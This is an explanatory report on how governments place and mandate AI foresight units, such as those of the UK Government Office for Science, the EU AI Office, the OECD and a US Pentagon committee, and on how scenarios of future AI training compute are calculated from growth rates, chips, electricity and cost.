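# How governments organise foresight units that build AI scenarios

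## What an AI foresight unit is and the terms it works with

An AI foresight unit is a team inside a public body, or commissioned by one, that studies several possible futures of artificial intelligence to inform policy. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, comes from such a team, and international bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) do similar work. The main argument for having a unit is that foresight lets policymakers step in before trends become "difficult or impossible to modify retroactively" (OECD, *AI's potential futures*).

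*Advanced AI*, a 2024 brief by Daan Juijn for the think tank International Center for Future Generations (now the Centre for Future Generations), recommended that the European Commission set up a foresight unit within its AI Office. The Office oversees general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, under the EU's AI Act. The unit would develop "several quantitative scenarios of future training compute budgets and inference capacities", meaning how much computing power developers will have to create models and to run them. It would then work with academics and civil society to map the capabilities and risks that might arise in each scenario.

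Juijn bases the argument on the history of the AI Act, which the Commission drafted before ChatGPT existed and legislators had to rework substantially once general-purpose models appeared. Juijn blamed a lack of foresight and warned that the Act could be out of date again before anyone had properly tried to enforce it. The AI Office already had the task of monitoring AI markets and technologies, but monitoring covers only what has already happened. Juijn thought the Office was well suited to foresight too, since its staff would learn to evaluate risky models and would deal directly with the large AI companies. If it was too late to add foresight to the Office's formal duties, the Commission could make it part of monitoring. The brief offers no evidence that a foresight unit would have seen general-purpose models coming in 2020 or 2021, so the history is better evidence that acting late causes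 problems than that a foresight unit would prevent them.

The unit studies how fast computing power is growing and algorithms are improving, and turns those trends into a few quantitative scenarios. For each scenario, it asks what AI systems built at that scale could do, what could go wrong, and whether existing policy would cope. The early steps rely on counting and the later ones on judgement, and an early mistake affects every step after it. Juijn's example was AI agents, systems that carry out long series of actions on a computer without step-by-step instructions. More compute would make capable agents possible, and developers could build them fairly easily on top of a general-purpose model. Agents would bring new risks at every point between the model's maker and its users, so legislators might have to move some legal duties "upstream", to the companies that make the underlying model.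 The same scenario also matters outside AI law, because more data centres would make the EU's renewable energy targets harder to meet and increase its dependence on imported chips.

### Training compute, inference capacity and their units

"Compute" means the computing power used to train or run AI. People count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are roughly the multiplications and additions that a chip performs. Training compute is the total number of operations used to create a model. It is written as a power of ten, so 10²⁶ is a one followed by 26 zeros, and 10²⁷ is ten times as much. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick, can perform at most about 2,000 trillion operations a second. At that rate, one H100 would need some 1,600 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is why Juijn associated runs of that size with clusters of 30,000 or more H100s. The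 largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

Inference is running a finished model to answer users' requests. One request takes very little compute compared with training, but the leading models have hundreds of millions of users, and the UK government expects inference to overtake training as the main source of the country's demand for compute. Inference capacity is the rate of computation available for this work, whereas training compute is the total used to train a model. Lee (2025) related the two in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculating that the largest data centre of December 2025 could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, more than 20 times a month.

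The same chips can do either job, so a scenario for one does not determine the other. Much government work on compute relies on Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that collects data on AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025. Within research and development, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training runs that produce finished models.

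Companies and governments often give capacity in gigawatts, a measure of electrical power. One gigawatt is enough for roughly a million US homes. OpenAI reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* interprets these figures as IT load, the power drawn by the computing equipment, without cooling and other overheads. Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, so OpenAI's computing power grew about 17 times over those two years, by Epoch AI's estimate, while its electrical power grew between nine and ten times. Converting gigawatts into FLOP is even less precise. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) repeats an estimate that a data centre of 1 to 5 gigawatts can support a training run of 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ FLOP, a thirtyfold range for a fivefold difference in power. The total also depends on which chips the developer uses and how long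 it runs them.

Effective compute adjusts training compute for better algorithms. Juijn defined it as the compute that would have been needed to train a model of a given ability if algorithms had not improved. If this year's algorithms match last year's quality with a third of the operations, which is about the yearly gain he cited, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP this year is equivalent to one of 3×10²⁶ FLOP last year. Researchers cannot measure effective compute directly, so they infer it from how well models perform. Estimates of the yearly gain in the *International AI Safety Report* range from twofold to sixfold.

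### Five ways to talk about 2030

Officials and researchers use terms like "forecast" and "scenario" loosely, and the difference matters most when a reader mistakes a what-if for a promise. The table gives five kinds of statement about the size of the largest training run in 2030. The forecast and the scenario are invented examples.

| Form | The largest training run in 2030 | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
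| Monitoring | The largest known run so far took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. | Look at the records of past runs. |
| Horizon scanning | Press reports describe plans for a data centre that could support a run of 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ FLOP. | Follow the plans and see whether anyone builds it. |
| Projection | If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest run will take about 1.5×10³⁰ FLOP. | Redo the sum and question the growth rate. |
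| Forecast | There is a 60% chance that the largest run will exceed 10²⁹ FLOP. | Wait until 2030 and score it. |
| Scenario | AI products earn less than investors hoped, spending falls, and the largest run is only a few times bigger than today's. Developers compete on price. | Ask whether the story is possible and hangs together. |

The monitoring entry is Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Developers may well have made larger runs without disclosing them. The horizon-scanning entry comes from press reports, collected by Juijn in 2024, about "Stargate", a 5-gigawatt supercomputer that Microsoft and OpenAI were said to be planning. Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs like these. *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight 2025* (2025), from the UK Government Office for Science, defines it as covering threats, risks, emerging issues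 and opportunities "beyond the Parliamentary term".

A projection and a forecast can contain the same number. The projection holds only if its assumptions do, whereas a forecaster commits to what will happen. In the *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary from the UN's climate panel (the IPCC), a projection becomes a forecast once somebody labels it "most likely". By that test, the *International AI Safety Report* uses the wrong word when it cites "forecasts" in which training compute could rise 125-fold by 2030 before shortages of energy, chips or data stopped it. This is a projection of what the limits would allow. Applied to Grok 4, it gives about 6×10²⁸ FLOP. The figure in the table is 24 times higher because it rests on the same report's calculation that the current trend would bring a 3,000-fold increase. A policy team that saw either number without its assumptions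 could easily plan for conditions that don't arise.

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, usually without a probability. *AI Scenarios 2030* says that its scenarios "are not predictions" and that the real future may mix elements of several. Projections can supply a scenario's numbers, but according to the IPCC a scenario often needs more, such as a description of the surrounding conditions. This distinction matters for the wording of the 2024 proposal, because a unit that draws a low, a middle and a high curve for training compute has three projections. Epoch AI has published "conservative" and "aggressive" scenarios of this sort for the number of very large models by 2030, made by changing the inputs to one calculation. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a Government Office for Science handbook for British officials, says that changing the inputs in this way leaves a model's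 assumptions about how the whole system works fixed, so the results become less reliable the further ahead one looks. In Juijn's scheme, the curves become full scenarios only with the unit's second job, when experts add what AI can do in each case and what that would mean.

### Why start from compute

An AI model is the product of data, algorithms and compute, and Juijn gave four reasons for governing AI through compute. Nobody can copy a chip the way they copy software. Large data centres need land and power, which makes them easier for outsiders to find than an algorithm on a hard drive. Compute comes in units that companies can report and others can verify. Finally, few companies supply it. In 2023 Nvidia designed between 80% and 95% of AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML made all of the most advanced machines for printing them.

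In newer figures, Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of the world's total AI computing capacity at just over 60%, with much of the rest in chips from Google and Amazon. This is a different measure from Juijn's, but it suggests that Nvidia has serious rivals. Ownership has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

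These were arguments for regulating compute. Compute is also useful for foresight because researchers can observe new capacity while it is being built, whereas they have no comparable record of algorithms yet to be invented. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and Epoch AI's researchers follow construction through satellite images and permits. They already expect Meta's Hyperion site to hold the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of the largest data centre known today.

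However, compute is harder to count than the four reasons imply. Developers often don't disclose the size of their training runs. When they disclose too little for a direct estimate, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's performance, including its scores on standard tests. That is reasonable for a database, but a foresight unit that used those estimates to learn how compute affects performance would be reasoning in a circle. It is also not always clear what to count, such as whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a large model that wrote training material for it.

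A more serious problem is that compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks even though the company had very probably trained it with less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training, in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text. Post-training used to take about a hundredth of the compute of that first stage, but in late 2024 developers found ways to train models to reason step by step, which made it much more productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer who had been spending $200 million on the first stage and $2 million on the second could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on the first and $2 million on the second. Measures of effective compute do reflect such savings,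 but only afterwards. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with its next flagship model, so the episode looks like a temporary break in the relationship between compute and ability.

A developer can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or try many answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating inference, gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute when answering. Existing legal thresholds count only training compute. Under the AI Act, for instance, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, however much compute it uses afterwards. A foresight unit that used the legal measure would miss capability gained after training, which is a good reason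 to track inference capacity as well, as the proposal requires.

Even a perfect count of compute would not show which abilities a larger model will have. Juijn conceded that developers can expect more compute to improve a model but cannot reliably predict which abilities will improve, and he quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called such predictions a "fun guessing game". For example, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, models did not get steadily better at adding large numbers as they grew; their scores jumped once users prompted them to work step by step. The same amount of compute can therefore correspond to several levels of capability, so a unit needs people who know the models well to judge which levels deserve a scenario.

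## Where governments place these units and what mandate they give them

People who know the models that well are scarce in government. Where a foresight unit sits affects whether it can hire them, how much AI companies tell it, and whether anyone outside government sees its results. The table lists five public bodies that study the future of AI or must follow its development: a central science office, a regulator, a scientific service, an international secretariat and a committee created by law.

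| Body | Basis for its work | Access to AI companies | What it publishes | Duty to update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Government Office for Science | Government decision | Through the AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement with developers | Scenarios labelled "not a statement of policy" | No date in law; it revised its 2023 scenarios in 2026 |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision and the AI Act | Legal power to demand information | Its own analysis, without companies' trade secrets | Continuous monitoring, but no duty to produce scenarios |
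| Joint Research Centre | Part of the European Commission | No power to demand information | Scientific reports | Depends on its work programme |
| OECD Strategic Foresight Unit | Part of the OECD secretariat | No power to demand information | Reports overseen by member governments | No date in its published mandate |
| US AI Futures Steering Committee | Act of Congress | No power in the act to demand information | The unclassified part of its report | One report, due by 31 January 2027 |

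Only the US committee has a legal deadline for a foresight report, and it has to write only one. The lack of a legal deadline for later reports is a weakness in all five mandates because AI scenarios age quickly. The Government Office for Science cites figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on how long a software task the best models can complete about half the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase between the UK's first set of scenarios and its second.

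### How the UK divides the work

A foresight team under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Angela McLean, produces the UK's published scenarios. It made the 2026 set with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the AI Security Institute, a part of DSIT that tests advanced models. A central office suits scenarios that every department is supposed to use. The Government Office for Science wants them to be "a shared baseline for cross-government thinking", and its staff help departments apply them through briefings, workshops and guidance. Each department then must work out what the scenarios would mean for its own area.

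Because the scenarios are not policy, the office can describe outcomes that a minister might not want to put in writing, such as a 2030 in which AI displaces many workers and most of the profits go abroad. The office also leaves out possible UK government responses so that officials can test their own ideas against each scenario. The drawback is that no department has to respond to the scenarios. Although the office is free to publish, it didn't release its first set, developed in 2023, until April 2025, when the evidence behind it was more than a year old.

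The AI Security Institute is in a better position to judge what models can do. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, describes it as a "start-up in government". The government founded it in 2023 with £100 million and exempted it from many civil service rules on hiring and pay. Within three months it had a team of leading AI researchers, and in 2025 the government pledged another £240 million. The institute has wide access to leading American models for testing, but this access depends on agreements with the developers, who could withdraw it.

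The institute also has a "strategic awareness team", whose work is close to what Juijn wanted from a foresight unit. Its staff study the main uncertainties about where AI is heading, track warning signs and write briefs for senior decision-makers. Negele and colleagues take this description from a job advertisement, so it is better evidence of what the institute wanted the team to do than of what the team has done. Outsiders can also check the briefs less easily than the published scenarios, because the briefs are for people in government.

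Other teams handle other parts of this work. Government analysts project how much compute the country will need. An AI and the Future of Work Unit deals with the effects on jobs, and the government also plans an AI Economics Institute. DSIT has a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to make the UK less dependent on foreign AI, and the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Defence and the Cabinet Office each have their own AI units. There is no official count of the staff who work on AI policy and follow the technology, but Negele and colleagues, citing an unnamed source in the UK government, estimate that DSIT and the institute alone have the equivalent of at least 300 working full-time.

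This division lets each team use the methods that suit its question, but the teams' assumptions can easily diverge. An economist might model the 2030 jobs market assuming that AI progress is about to slow, while an official on another team plans data centres assuming that it will continue. The shared baseline should help, but the Government Office for Science can only encourage other departments to use it.

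The baseline also starts later in the chain than Juijn's proposal, which begins with compute. The UK team begins with capabilities, asking whether progress slows, continues or takes off, and treats a compute shortage as one possible reason for a slowdown. An official who wanted to know how much compute the fastest scenario requires would have to connect that scenario to another team's projections. No single UK team appears to be responsible for the whole sequence from compute to capabilities to risks.

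### Scientific services and international secretariats

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, already employs foresight specialists. Its researchers supply evidence to the departments that write and enforce EU law. They do not regulate AI companies, so a forecast that embarrassed the regulator would cause fewer problems for them than for the AI Office. However, they have no right to see what the companies keep secret.

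The Commission already combines scientific staff with a regulator's access to information when it oversees large online platforms. Its Joint Research Centre hosts the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, whose scientists help enforce the rules for those platforms. An AI foresight team could work similarly, with its staff at the Joint Research Centre and some of its information coming from the AI Office. The Commission would first have to decide which company information the Office could share and what the scientists could publish.

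The OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit is further from both companies and enforcement. The OECD's *Anticipating and managing emerging global transformations* describes the unit's programme on AI and biotechnology. Staff build scenarios with experts and government officials to identify the most important uncertainties. They also run collective forecasting exercises, in which participants try to identify the disruptions likely to occur in the coming years. The results should help governments judge how probable different changes are and decide which to deal with first. The UK team, by contrast, treats the likelihood of its scenarios as outside its task. The OECD's approach would probably be more useful to a finance ministry choosing between two expensive precautions, provided that the probabilities are reasonably accurate.

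The unit does this work with the OECD's directorates for science and for public governance, and it runs an expert group on AI futures with OECD.AI, the organisation's AI policy team. Member governments oversee the results through the relevant committees. This gives the work an audience in many governments, but it also gives governments with very different interests in AI a say in what is published, which could make it harder to publish a blunt conclusion about one country or company. The unit's staff also work on biotechnology, emerging risks to critical systems and how governments can cooperate on regulation.

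### The US AI Futures Steering Committee

In December 2025 the US Congress required the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, as part of the annual act that authorises defence spending. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gave the Secretary of Defense until 1 April 2026 to do so. It lists thirteen senior officials by post as members, among them the deputy heads of the armed services and the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The Deputy Secretary of Defense, who is the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the military's second-ranking officer, co-chair the committee. The Secretary can add other members, including people from innovation centres that connect the military with companies and universities.

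The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist today, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. To prepare that policy, it must analyse where AI is heading over several time periods, including the most advanced models, AI agents, new kinds of chip and the infrastructure needed to run AI at large scale. It must assess how adversaries might use AI, how to defend against it, and how advanced AI would affect commanders and military networks. It must also produce a strategy for adopting AI that includes ways for people to override it, estimates of the money and staff required, and measurable goals.

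This mandate covers more of Juijn's sequence, from infrastructure through capabilities and risks to policy, than the other four do. However, the act does not require a range of scenarios or any figure for training compute, so the committee could comply with a single scenario. The mandate covers only defence, and members do not have to consult universities or civil society.

The committee has few resources for the size of its task. It must meet at least once every three months and report by 31 January 2027, and its mandate ends on 31 December 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, point out that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. They calculate that it might meet only three or four times before the report is due. Its members already have some of the busiest jobs in the Pentagon, and might pass the work to subordinates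 who can write a report that satisfies Congress but can't settle a disagreement between the Army and the Navy. Basumallik and colleagues also see some promise in the arrangement, because senior people can get a large bureaucracy to move and the Pentagon has used similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems.

It is hard to tell what the committee has done. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth to request a staff briefing on it within 60 days. As of 30 June, according to Basumallik and colleagues, no public material showed whether the Pentagon had set the committee up on time or whether it had met. The Pentagon's AI chief, who belongs to the committee by law, testified to Congress six weeks after the April deadline. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) covered military targeting, drones, data centres and the Pentagon's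 AI strategy, but did not mention the committee. The committee may still have been meeting, since the act doesn't require the Pentagon to announce its meetings.

Outsiders have since lost access to some information. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the Pentagon renamed Stanley's office the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that the office's redesigned website listed only two officials in late November and that spokespeople declined to describe other senior posts. The new name doesn't change the act or its deadlines. In October Trump also named four officials to lead a separate Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*,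 noted that the force has no statutory authority, so Congress has less control over it than over the committee.

In the same defence act, Congress also ordered a separate Pentagon team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. That team has until June 2027 to finish its method, four months after the committee's report is due. It has until 1 January 2028, the day after the committee's mandate ends, to assess the Pentagon's major AI systems. Unless the team shares early results, the committee will have to write about future systems without a standard assessment of current ones.

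A proposal from June 2026 would address several of these weaknesses. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, Harrigan (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" for the next year's defence act. The Pentagon's AI chief would run secret and public scenario exercises and war games, then write plans for how the government should respond to each crisis. At least half of the technical staff would need a graduate education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience. To keep their knowledge current, they would have access to placements of at least 90 days at leading AI companies and laboratories. The Pentagon would have to report to Congress every year and explain any targets it had missed.

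Harrigan's plan includes the dedicated staff and repeated reports that the committee lacks. But it focuses more narrowly on military threats, and much of its output would be secret. Its placements would bring foresight staff close to AI companies without giving the staff power to regulate them. The placements could also create a conflict of interest, since staff may hope to work for those companies later.

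### Should a regulator do the foresight?

Juijn's case for the EU AI Office rested on its expertise and its closeness to the companies. The Office also has a legal mandate to gather information from developers, which Negele and colleagues describe as unique in the world. This would be useful to a foresight unit because the Office can ask developers how much compute they used, which outside analysts often have to guess. Its staff also see test results and safety documents, which would help them judge what the next generation of models might be able to do.

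This access is incomplete. Juijn himself warned that a company could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP without the AI Office knowing, because the AI Act does not require developers to report models they use only for research and prototyping. A foresight unit would want to know about those models, since they show what companies may release in a year. The Office must also protect the trade secrets it learns. If its scenarios relied on a company's confidential plans, it would have to make the numbers less precise or keep the scenarios inside the Commission, and academics could not check them properly.

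Enforcement could also leave too few staff for foresight. Juijn's own figures illustrate the risk. In 2024 the AI Office was planning to have about 100 employees by the end of 2025, only some of them technical specialists. Juijn assumed that 20 would be, and that half of those would be busy with other work, such as drafting codes of practice. If the number of very large models grew in line with compute, the remaining ten specialists could have more than 100 models to oversee in 2026. He called these projections very rough and said there might be far fewer models, but he still thought the Office might have to concentrate on a handful and check the others only lightly. A manager would then find it hard to keep two specialists on scenarios for 2030 when a company was about to release a risky model.

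The same brief contains a reply to this. Juijn also recommended that the Office use compute trends to project how many specialists it would need, and hire accordingly. This is foresight work too, and a regulator has an obvious reason to fund it. A unit that could forecast how many models would cross the legal threshold next year would be harder to cut than one that only wrote about the distant future. The risk is that this short-term work would take up all of the unit's time.

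A regulator also has a stake in what its forecasters find. If a unit inside the AI Office concluded that training compute had become a poor guide to risk, it would give companies an argument against the AI Act's compute threshold, which its own colleagues enforce. A forecast of severe danger would help the Office ask for a larger budget. Companies may also answer an official's questions about their future plans less freely if the official's institution can fine them. Even if the staff are honest, outsiders would need to see their assumptions and methods before trusting the results, and a regulator's confidentiality duties make that harder.

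Juijn also worried about pay. In 2024 technical staff at the large AI companies typically earned $400,000 a year or more, while similar jobs at the AI Office paid €50,000 to €60,000. He suggested higher salaries, which he expected to be politically difficult, or closer work with academics and civil society. The problem comes more from the Commission's pay rules than from housing the unit in a regulator, so moving it to the Joint Research Centre would probably not help. The UK dealt with the problem by exempting the AI Security Institute from the normal pay rules. A foresight unit may also need fewer of the highest-paid engineers than a testing team, because many of its staff would be forecasters, economists and policy specialists.

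By the end of 2025 Juijn was less optimistic about the AI Office. In the report they led, he and Negele credit the Office with attracting an impressive group of researchers but find its team too small to follow AI progress for the EU institutions, let alone the member states. Its starting budget was €46 million, less than half of what the UK's institute began with, although the Office covers a much larger population and has enforcement duties that the institute does not. It hires slowly and has no mandate for defence or national security, which remain the responsibility of member states. Negele and colleagues list the Office's six units at the time, which dealt with robotics, compliance, safety, innovation policy, social uses of AI and health. None had "foresight" in its title.

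The Office could still use Juijn's fallback and treat foresight as part of its existing duty to monitor AI markets and technologies. This would be quick because the Office's mandate would not need amending. But a task without its own staff, budget or deadline is easy to put off, and the people doing the monitoring would often have something more urgent to report. The US committee has the same problem with resources, even though Congress set out its foresight duties in law, but it does have a deadline.

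National governments in Europe fill only part of the gap. France created INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security, by bringing together existing organisations. The national security secretariat and the economics ministry jointly supervise it. Unlike the AI Office, INESIA can work on national security. Critics cited by Negele and colleagues say its budget is less stable than the UK institute's and its member organisations may become rivals. Germany had no equivalent body in late 2025. It had AI teams in the Federal Chancellery, at least five ministries and the federal information security agency, but nobody had made a concerted effort to recruit leading researchers into government.

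Negele and colleagues think that Europe needs much more capacity to follow progress towards AGI, which they consider plausible between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. They say labour ministries need to know which jobs AI might automate first, military planners need to know whether it will favour attack or defence, and diplomats need to know which countries have access to the best systems. In 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that the EU had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 when it negotiated its current budget, but that she now expected this in 2026.

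The comparison with the UK is the weaker part of their argument. They suggest that the UK's expertise helped it to host the first international AI summit, gain access to American models and secure £31 billion of investment in AI infrastructure. But the summit took place in 2023, the same year the government founded the institute, and the UK's close relations with the United States could explain much of the access and investment. Their figures on budgets and hiring are better evidence that the AI Office would struggle to do the work with the resources it had.

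Their main recommendation is for the Commission's president to request an "AGI Preparedness Report", similar to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. It would cover how Europe can benefit from AGI while staying sovereign, prepare its institutions for rapid change, and help keep the world stable. A report to the president would avoid some of the problems of a regulator, since its authors would have no rules to enforce and could address every part of the Commission. But a single report on a fast-moving technology would soon need updating, and the Commission would still have to decide who should do that.

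## How scenarios of future training compute are calculated

Juijn's proposal starts with a few projections of how much compute developers will use to train their largest models. Analysts can extend the past growth rate, or they can add up the chips, electricity and time that a future training run would need. Extending the growth rate takes a few minutes, while adding up these requirements takes much longer but can show that the growth rate is impossible to sustain.

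### Extending the trend

The formula is the one for compound interest, where n is the number of years:

future compute = today's compute × (yearly growth factor)ⁿ

GPT-4 took roughly 2×10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, so a projection for 2030 multiplies that number by the growth factor seven times.

| Growth per year | Increase over seven years | Largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 128 times | 2.6×10²⁷ FLOP |
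| 3 times | about 2,200 times | 4.4×10²⁸ FLOP |
| 4 times | about 16,000 times | 3.3×10²⁹ FLOP |
| 5 times | about 78,000 times | 1.6×10³⁰ FLOP |

The projection depends mostly on the growth factor. An annual factor that is only 10% too high almost doubles the estimate for 2030. Growth rates are also easy to misread. The Government Office for Science quotes a statement that training compute has grown "by more than 400% each year" since 2010, which literally means more than fivefold growth a year. According to the title of the Epoch AI page it cites, compute doubles roughly every six months, which is fourfold growth a year, or an increase of 300%. Over seven years, the two readings differ by a factor of almost five.

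Many sources give a doubling time instead of an annual growth factor. Dividing 12 by the doubling time in months and raising two to that power gives the growth factor. A doubling time of ten months, for example, means that training compute grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year.

The starting point has a smaller effect. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts Google's Gemini Ultra, also a 2023 model, at 5×10²⁵ FLOP, two and a half times as much as GPT-4. Starting from Gemini Ultra would multiply every figure in the table by 2.5, equivalent to about eight months of growth at a rate of fourfold a year.

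A unit can also check its projections against later models. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 25 times as much training compute as GPT-4, so the largest training run had grown about fourfold a year. Twofold growth would have produced a run of 10²⁶ FLOP by then, a fifth of Grok 4's compute. A "low" scenario drawn up in 2023 at that rate would have needed revising within two years.

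Kumar and Manning worked with four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Projected five years from Grok 4, that interval alone gives a range of 5×10²⁹ to 4×10³⁰ FLOP.

However, in mid-2026 Grok 4 was still the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of. If nobody had done a larger one, average growth since GPT-4 would have fallen to about 2.6 times a year. Secrecy could explain some of this, but developers had also changed how they used their chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You describes companies "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best training methods. In the same article, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas calls such experiments essential before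 a company commits to a long and costly run. A foresight unit therefore can't tell from the growth rate whether a quiet year means that growth has slowed or that developers are preparing for a big jump.

### Building up from the parts

The other calculation multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × top speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × length of the run in seconds

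Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100 chips for 100 days. Each can perform about 2×10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 30% of that speed. The result is about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of Grok 4. (The 30% and the 100 days are round numbers for illustration, not xAI's figures.)

An analyst can then base the number of chips on the sites companies are building. Epoch AI expects Meta's planned Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which could complete about 2×10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run would reach about 3×10²⁸ FLOP by then. Meta could match that trend only by using the whole site for one run for nearly five months. A company might prefer to share a site among several jobs, or to connect several sites for one run, though linking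 sites this way is still uncommon.

Training compute has grown partly because training runs have become longer, which cannot continue for long. According to Epoch AI, the length of leading runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Chips and algorithms improve while a run is under way, so beyond about nine months a developer would do better to start later with better equipment. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

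The supply of chips is also growing more slowly than training runs. Juniewicz and You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026 that the computing power of new AI chips was growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. One training run uses a small part of the world's chips, so the largest run can outgrow production for several years if its developer takes chips away from experiments and users or buys a larger share of the world's supply. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their share because their revenue and investment are growing fast. Epoch AI expects they may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total production. Speeding up production would then be hard, since AI companies already invest close to $1 trillion a year.

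These figures suggest a more careful projection than any row of the first table. If training compute grows fivefold a year until mid-2027 and then 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip production, the largest run in mid-2030 would use about 2×10²⁹ FLOP, an eighth of what the fivefold trend gives.

Epoch AI publishes growth rates for several quantities that an official might call "AI compute". The table extends each growth rate for four years. The electrical power figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

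| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time | Increase over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of leading training runs | 5 times | 5 months | 625 times |
| Cost of leading training runs | 3.5 times | 7 months | 150 times |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3 times | 7 months | 120 times |
| Computing power of new AI chips | 2.5 times | 9 months | 39 times |
| Electrical power of the largest data centre | 2.3 times | 10 months | 28 times |

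The growth rate for the largest data centre's computing capacity is the least certain of these. It is based on only ten observations, several of them from the same sites as they expanded. When Epoch AI varied the data to reflect possible errors, the estimate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year.

### Power, chips, data and money

Projections of training compute need an upper limit. The best-known one in government work comes from an OECD working paper. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers could make a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030. The estimate comes from a 2024 analysis by Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, who calculated how large a run each scarce input would allow, with the most restrictive input setting the limit.

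The ceiling of ten thousand times GPT-4's training compute is 2×10²⁹ FLOP. Reaching it in seven years requires compute to grow about 3.7-fold a year, so the twofold and threefold curves stay below it. The fourfold curve passes it near the end of 2029, and fivefold growth from Grok 4 would reach it by spring 2029. The ceiling is uncertain, and the 125-fold limit in the *International AI Safety Report*, applied to Grok 4, is about a third as high.

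Sevilla and colleagues expected electricity to become the limit around 2030. A run at the ceiling would draw about 6 gigawatts. When they wrote, all US data centres together used around 20 gigawatts, and the whole country averaged 477. Few local grids could supply 6 gigawatts to one customer, so the developer would probably split the run among several sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra. At the same efficiency and length of run, the 1.6×10³⁰ FLOP on the fivefold curve would need nearly 50 gigawatts. Fivefold growth until 2030 therefore needs either chips much more efficient than the OECD's figure assumes or an extraordinary building programme.

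Chips look less restrictive. If they run at 30% of their top speed, as assumed earlier, a nine-month run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would need the equivalent of about 14 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the computing power of 20.2 million H100s, so the run would need about 70% of that total. But if the total kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the run would need only about 2% of it by the end of 2029.

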